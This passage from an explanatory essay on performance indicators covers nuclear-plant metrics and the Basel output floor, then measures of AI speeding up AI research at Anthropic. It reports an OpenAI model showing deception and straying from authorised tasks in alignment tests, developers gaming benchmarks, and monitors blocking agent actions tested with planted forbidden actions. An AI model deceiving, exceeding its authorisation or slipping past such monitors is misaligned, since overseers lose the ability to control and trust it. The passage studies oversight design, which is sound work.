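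A second test is to look for results that are too regular or too good. If 100 plants each average one scram a year and the scrams occur at random, about 37 plants should have none in a given year, 37 should have one, 18 should have two and 8 should have more. If 95 plants report exactly one, someone is adjusting the figures. Results bunched just below a threshold are another sign of adjustment. But a plant that leaves out a random third of its events will still show natural-looking variation, and real improvement can look suspiciously good. The test is useless for catastrophes, because honest and dishonest plants will both report zero.

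A good record can also come from the way people fill gaps in the data. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes an estimate of how often plants correctly handled exercise tasks such as classifying an emergency. The estimate was 51 failures in 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96 percent. Staff had counted a task as a success unless an inspection report mentioned a problem, so any failure that inspectors overlooked raised the rate.

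The designer can also check whether the indicator still ranks known cases correctly. Before introducing its new system, the NRC tried the indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already classed as superior, average, declining or in need of close watching. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less effective at separating those in the middle. In a similar check, an indicator for radioactive releases flagged none of six good performers and only four of 11 poor ones.

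These checks depend on the labels being right. Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, was in the average group. In March 2002, staff found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of its reactor vessel. According to the NRC, the plant named too little attention to nuclear safety as one of the root causes. The label may have been fair when managers gave it, but an indicator that matched the label would have passed the test without revealing this danger.

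Near misses are better than managers' opinions for testing an indicator. The NRC tested "scrams with complications" on events from 2003 to 2006 that its analysts had identified as possible steps towards an accident, or that had led to special inspections. The indicator picked up every event that involved a scram and for which there was enough information. The result is encouraging, but the test did not cover dangers that develop without a scram, such as slow corrosion.

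For the last test, the designer collects a few extra measures from the start, attaches no consequences to them, and keeps them in reserve. If the main indicator improves while the reserve measures do not, the improvement may not be real. A reserve measure loses some of its value once the regulator acts on it, so the designer needs several. Staff may also collect these measures carelessly if nobody seems to use them. Like the other tests, this one can only cover dangers that somebody thought to measure.

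### The floor under banks' own models

A regulator that finds gaming can limit what people gain from it and keep the indicator. The Basel Committee, which agrees international standards for bank regulation, did this in 2017 with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, but the total must be at least:

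72.5 percent × the total under the regulators' standard method

Suppose the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own model, used honestly, gives 80. A bank that understates its estimates to get 60 would lower its figure by 20 without the floor, but by only 7.5 with the floor at 72.5.

Countries are adopting the floor slowly and at different times. In the European Union it began at 50 percent in 2025, stands at 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain scheduled its version to begin in January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, then decided to rework it after banks objected.

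The argument for a crude rule is that banks have fewer ways to manipulate it. The standard method gives every loan in a broad class the same weight, so a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by underestimating its borrowers' risk, as the German banks did.

The argument against the floor is that a crude rule treats safe and risky loans in the same class alike. Suppose a bank can choose between two sets of loans that both score 100 under the standard method. An honestly built model scores the safer set at 50 and the riskier set at 70. If those loans are the bank's whole business, the floor raises both scores to 72.5. The riskier loans pay more interest and need no extra capital, so the floor encourages the bank to choose them. In practice the floor applies to the bank's total, so this incentive exists only at banks whose models put that total below the floor.

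GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a 2016 opinion article written while the committee was still consulting, also objected that supervisors could already reject bad models and that a separate limit on borrowing already applied regardless of risk. A high floor would give banks little reason to keep paying for good models. Banks would also lose some of the differences of opinion about risk that help prevent them all from selling the same assets at once.

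Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how much banks distort their models and how much risk varies within each standard class. The floor seems a reasonable compromise because it removes the largest gains from gaming and still lets a bank benefit somewhat from being safer. Where it applies, it may also lead banks to estimate risk more honestly, since a bank already at the floor gains nothing by understating its risk further. Supervisors could then use those estimates to look for risky loans that the standard method misses.

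### How to change an indicator safely

Revision gives the people being measured a chance to weaken the rule. The operators of a plant close to a threshold gain the most from a looser definition and know the most about the definition's faults, so their complaint may be both self-interested and correct. NEI's request in 2000 came very late, but INPO had been making the same argument for 15 years. Revision can also tighten a rule. In March 2000, the NRC reviewed plants' past data and lowered the threshold for scrams with loss of heat removal from 4 to 2.

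An indicator's definition therefore needs a written review date, just as its threshold does. Between reviews, the regulator should change the indicator only for an urgent safety reason. Before each review, it should publish the reasons for any proposed change and the results that would count for or against it, as the NRC did for its trial. It should also apply the new version to past data and publish which plants would cross a threshold, so that everyone can see if the only effect is to clear three plants that are already in difficulty.

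Reviewers should not be defending their own work. For one review of its oversight system, the NRC chose staff who had not recently helped run the system and had no substantial ties to its original design. People from the industry can give evidence to the reviewers without having a vote.

Every change to an indicator also makes its new figures harder to compare with its old ones. The NRC's old heat-removal indicator flagged a plant with more than two events in three years, and its replacement flags a plant with more than one event in one year. If the same events counted under both, a plant with one event every year would have been flagged by the old version but not by the new one, even though the plant had not changed. Running both versions side by side shows how much of a change in the figures comes from the definition.

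The overlap has to be long enough to reveal differences between the versions. If a new version misses 14 percent of scrams, as the NRC's proposed replacement probably would have, it has about a 30 percent chance of missing none of the first eight. The identical results in the trial were therefore weak evidence that the versions were equivalent. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one difference would require about 20 scrams, or 15 months at the same rate. For rarer events, a long enough overlap could take decades, so rechecking old records is the only practical choice.

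Some indicators should be retired. The NRC used to track what share of the warning sirens around plants worked when tested. As local authorities switched to the national public alert system, fewer plants had sirens to report on, so the NRC retired the indicator and introduced one for the readiness of emergency centres. In 2000, it had dropped an indicator of containment leakage because staff doubted that the figure meant much. In both cases, the old data are worth keeping, with a note of why the series stopped.

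### When no indicator is better

An indicator is worse than none if people make worse decisions with it than without it. Pate described a plant that an NRC regional office had pressed to reduce its backlog of repair orders. Staff became reluctant to report defects, and INPO's inspectors later found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they saw were missing from the repair system. The backlog looked better, but managers no longer had a full list of what needed fixing. The NRC thought the plant had reacted inappropriately, but its own staff had also found plants manipulating maintenance figures of this kind, especially where goals had been set and plants were compared with one another.

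The NRC and INPO agreed that such figures can help a plant's own managers but are unsuitable for comparing plants across the industry. Limiting a figure to internal use is often better than abolishing it, because the people who do the work keep the information and have less reason to distort it.

Random inspections can show whether an indicator is worth keeping. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are dangerous and a regulator can inspect 20 a year. Inspecting 20 at random would find two dangerous plants on average. Inspecting the 20 with the worst scores is worthwhile only if it finds more than two, and it could find fewer if the operators of dangerous plants are better at hiding defects. The regulator could use the scores to choose 15 plants and choose the other five at random, then compare the share of dangerous plants in each group. Five random inspections a year would find only one dangerous plant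 every two years on average, so the comparison would take a long time. Until it is complete, the regulator should not exempt a plant from inspection because of a good score.

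## Working through one case, the speed-up of AI research by AI

The NRC has four decades of data on reactor shutdowns and still argues with the nuclear industry about how to count them. Indicators of how much AI speeds up AI research are much newer, and their faults are only starting to appear. The fullest public evidence is about one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Why faster AI research could be dangerous

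In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design even better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where researchers, officials and company staff discussed how this might begin. They identified two main dangers: people understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

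Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this speed-up "recursive self-improvement", where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point. According to The Decoder, Anthropic worries that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

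Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends on how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much more work the next generation takes. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next generation takes 8 months and the one after that 5.3, and any number of generations would fit into 36 months unless some other resource ran out. But if each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, they all take 12 months.

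Some experts at the workshop expected rapid progress towards full automation, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Most participants still agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

As before, a designer can draw a path to catastrophe, in which AI does more of the research, progress speeds up, human review falls behind, and a company builds or uses a dangerous model without recognising the danger. The barriers include human review, automatic monitoring of AI agents, tests before a model is used, and the ability to stop.

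Outsiders can see little of this path. Companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it, and only they know how much computation their experiments take or how often a reviewer misses an error. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge depended almost entirely on what companies chose to disclose.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how fast the company was improving its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computation, headcount and research efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items that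 it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

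The result also depended on the unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The research group Epoch AI separately analysed public data and found an acceleration in three measures of capability but none in a fourth.

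METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computation used for experiments. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

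(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its computation for research, progress doubles. Labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent, and computation alone by 37 percent. On this reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The correction depends on how much research computation Anthropic actually added. Someone could also credit AI with part of that increase if the company bought more computation because AI had made experiments more worthwhile.

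The cause of the speed-up affects what would slow it down. A speed-up that comes mostly from extra computation is limited by money and chips, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict computation for research. One that comes mostly from AI's own work could continue as the models improve. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident of this and changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times.

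### Why staff estimates are hard to use

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and one person's productivity gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by as much.

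Even an accurate survey would not establish how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. After an earlier survey suggested a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. A true twelvefold gain would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress by Anthropic's estimate, but would more than double it by Redwood's.

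A randomised trial would avoid self-reports, but reactivity can bias its results too. In one trial, METR (2026) found that developers held back work they expected AI to speed up, presumably to avoid the risk of having to do it without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be impractical to study.

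### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In August 2026, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A longer, private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

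METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall. "Less than 2" and "about 2" could both describe an estimate of 1.97, but only the first suggests that the company was safely below the threshold. This one case does not prove that Anthropic chose its wording to give that impression.

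METR had found a different problem in Anthropic's February report, which relied heavily on a survey of staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the survey had only 16 respondents, and that models were already doing too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative. In its original review, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

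On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR also took the acceleration seriously but described the evidence for it differently.

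Including expected acceleration in the rule is sensible, because a company that waited for clear proof might have little time left to respond. But the company makes the forecast itself, so it can avoid triggering the threshold by leaving its forecast unchanged. It should therefore record its forecasts and the evidence for them at fixed dates, so that an outsider can later compare the forecasts with what happened.

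Anyone writing a rule based on observed acceleration has to specify how certain the estimate must be. If we treat METR's confidence interval for the index as a rough probability range, there is about a 40 percent chance that the pace had more than doubled. A company should therefore act before the best estimate reaches 2 if doing so would do it little harm.

Other developers have drawn the line elsewhere. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 reserved its highest level, "Critical", for either a superhuman AI researcher or progress that delivered a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Doubling the pace of progress would not meet the second test. A lower level, "High", applied once a model helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to progress substantially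 faster than historical rates, which leaves more room for judgement.

Companies also revise these definitions. In 2023 OpenAI put automated research under a broader category called model autonomy, which it replaced in 2025 with one for AI self-improvement. One criterion in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which concerns ability rather than pace. When a company changes a definition, it should publish how its current models score under both versions, for the same reasons that apply to a nuclear regulator.

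### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

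Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help rivals go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

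This is a serious argument, because the most useful data for judging the risk could also be the most useful for increasing it. But it is not a reason to keep the evidence secret from everyone. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A government office could read the full report without giving it to OpenAI, if it could keep the report secure.

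METR has some of the independence that the auditors in Gujarat lacked. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. But Anthropic chose to invite METR and could decline to invite it again. METR agreed to a similar arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risks of AI agents inside four companies. The companies had to approve any release of their non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the report.

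### Share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of the four main candidate indicators to understand, and companies can calculate it from records they already keep. But it is a poor guide to the pace of research. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

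Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research can go at most twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A large rise in the total amount of code may be more informative than the share written by AI. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses such a rise at Anthropic to estimate how much faster its researchers work, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

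The indicator also has little room left to rise. News headlines in 2026 about the same Anthropic paper put Claude's share of the code at 80 percent and at more than 90 percent, so the figure may depend on what one counts. A rise from 90 to 99 percent would look small, but it would cut the share written by people from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Engineers could raise the share by accepting long-winded code, and managers could raise it by choosing which projects to include. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of changes, find out who wrote them, and see how much of the code was still in use six months later. Publishing the figure probably does little to help rivals build better models. But Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so the figure is also an advertisement, and a competitor with a lower share may press its staff to use AI whether or not it helps.

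### Share of research led by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct indicator of the danger. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

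Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other work records, and that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work. It reports no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have been at most 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together, which the 26 percent figure leaves out. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude leads the tasks that matter most, such as deciding which experiment to run.

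The figure will also rise without any change in the work if a newer model rates AI's contribution higher, or if staff start writing more about Claude in their messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. An evaluator could have people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings, and use one version of the model to rate the records from both months.

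It is unclear whether a company would want to push this indicator up or down. German banks always gained from a lower risk estimate, but an AI company may want a high figure for investors and a low one for regulators. Anthropic published its estimate two months before its stock-market listing and in the same month that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Critics can read such figures as sales talk, while METR complained that the August report understated the acceleration.

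The evidence alone did not determine public reactions either. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators. Anthropic says it publishes the measurements to better inform the public and governments. Publishing them could also lead rivals to automate faster, which would make the forecast of a race partly self-fulfilling.

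### Length of task AI can complete

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Outsiders can estimate it for any released model without the developer's records. It is a leading indicator because a model that can finish a research task that takes a person a week might soon be doing much of the research.

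METR (2026) warned in January that these estimates had typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and that the true figure for one Claude model might be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, a twofold error equals four months of progress. METR also found that the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

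Developers can raise the figure by training on similar tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, published descriptions reveal what many of the test tasks involve, and only 14 tasks covered an important part of the range. A company could buy practice material on those subjects without seeing the exact questions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about a third of the tasks in the largest set behind the measure have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training.

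Neither criticism proves that developers have gamed the measure, since customer demand is also a reason to train models on coding and cybersecurity. An evaluator can test for gaming by writing new tasks, keeping them private, and comparing models' scores on the new and existing tasks. This test requires access to the models, and the unreleased models matter most here. Publishing the horizon reveals little about how to build a better model, but it gives companies a record to beat. METR itself says that small differences between the leading models mean very little.

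### Progress per unit of computation

If a company needs less computation each year to reach the same ability, its methods are improving. Suppose that reaching a certain test score took 3 × 10²⁵ operations two years ago, 10²⁵ one year ago and 2 × 10²⁴ now. The requirement fell by a factor of 3 in the first year and 5 in the second. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count as equal progress, progress was about 1.46 times as fast in the second year as in the first.

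This is the best of the four indicators for separating better research from bigger spending. But it does not show who improved the methods, and it has the faults of whatever test defines "the same ability". If it counted only the final training run, it would also miss a large increase in experiments. Tadepalli makes a similar objection to METR's estimate.

A company could improve its figure by leaving out failed runs, or by ignoring the computation that went into a larger model it had distilled. To check the figure, an evaluator would need the company's computing records, and could compare them with its bills for chips and electricity. METR saw data of this kind at Anthropic, but the public cannot see it.

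Rivals would learn more from this indicator than from the other three, especially if the company also explained which methods had produced the gain. Investors might treat a good result as a sign of lower future costs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Because there are only a few leading companies, one of them could use even a total to estimate the others' figures, so the total might have to be rounded or delayed.

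### AI test scores as indicators of risk

Two of the four candidates depend on tests, and AI tests quickly become too easy. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, a better model cannot score much higher, so the test can no longer measure how fast models are improving. Developers can replace it with a harder one, but then have to work out how the old and new scores compare. They can also choose which results to publish.

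Another weakness of safety tests is that scores on many of them rise closely with general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues found this in 2024 when they compared scores across dozens of language models. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". An overlapping team later developed MASK, a test that measures whether a model states what it believes separately from whether its beliefs are correct. On this test, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

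A score's close relation to general ability is a serious problem when a developer uses the score as evidence that a barrier works, but less of one when the purpose is to track how fast AI is advancing. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Test results can nevertheless change what a company does. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

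This indicator had three advantages over a general score. It measured behaviour close to the feared harm, OpenAI had standards to compare it with, and OpenAI got the result while it could still cancel the release. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and could have decided differently. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To tell whether that model was safer or just better at passing the tests, an outsider would need to run tests that OpenAI had not used while developing it.

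### An illustrative set of indicators

The four candidates mostly measure how fast the danger is growing, so a designer also needs indicators of the barriers. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it subverts the people overseeing it.

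Anthropic already publishes some figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it was carried out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocks among the more than one billion decisions that month.

A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad actions. An evaluator could tell which by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor stops. If it stopped 180 of 200, its detection rate would be 90 percent. If all 21,000 blocks were justified and real violations were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the monitor would have missed about 2,300 real violations.

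The table sketches a set that a company could use. It is an illustration, and no company has adopted it in this form.

| Indicator | Owner | Outside check | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in ability compared with a fixed past period | Chief scientist | Evaluator runs private tests on unreleased models | 1 March 2027 |
| Progress per unit of computation, including experiments | Head of computing | Evaluator inspects computing records; government receives the figures in confidence | 1 March 2027 |
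| Share of research led by AI | Head of research operations | People rate a random sample without seeing the AI's ratings | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the rating model changes |
| Share of planted forbidden actions that the monitor stops | Head of security | Evaluator chooses the actions and the dates | 1 February 2027 |
| Share of planted errors that human reviewers find | Head of engineering | Evaluator keeps the list of errors | 1 February 2027 |

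The table leaves out the share of code because that share is close to its maximum. It also leaves out task length because the private tests in the first row measure something similar for unreleased models. The company could still publish both as background information.

Each indicator needs a consequence as well. For example, the company might stop giving its agents more freedom if the monitor caught fewer than 95 percent of planted actions, however well it did on everything else. The company could raise that minimum if research sped up, because more progress would then happen during each month of weak oversight. With 200 planted actions, a monitor that truly catches 95 percent would score below 93 percent about one time in ten, so the company would need a rule for repeating the test after a narrow failure.

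The designer also has to consider how companies will behave when several of them use the same rule. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to dispute the measurement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. The indicators in the first two rows could help outsiders verify this, but only if every participant gave the same evaluators access and used the same definitions.

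A company can currently refuse such an arrangement unless a law or contract requires it. Toner and colleagues reviewed the first transparency laws for advanced AI and found that they did not focus on the automation of research, so a company could probably stop publishing most of these figures without breaking those laws.
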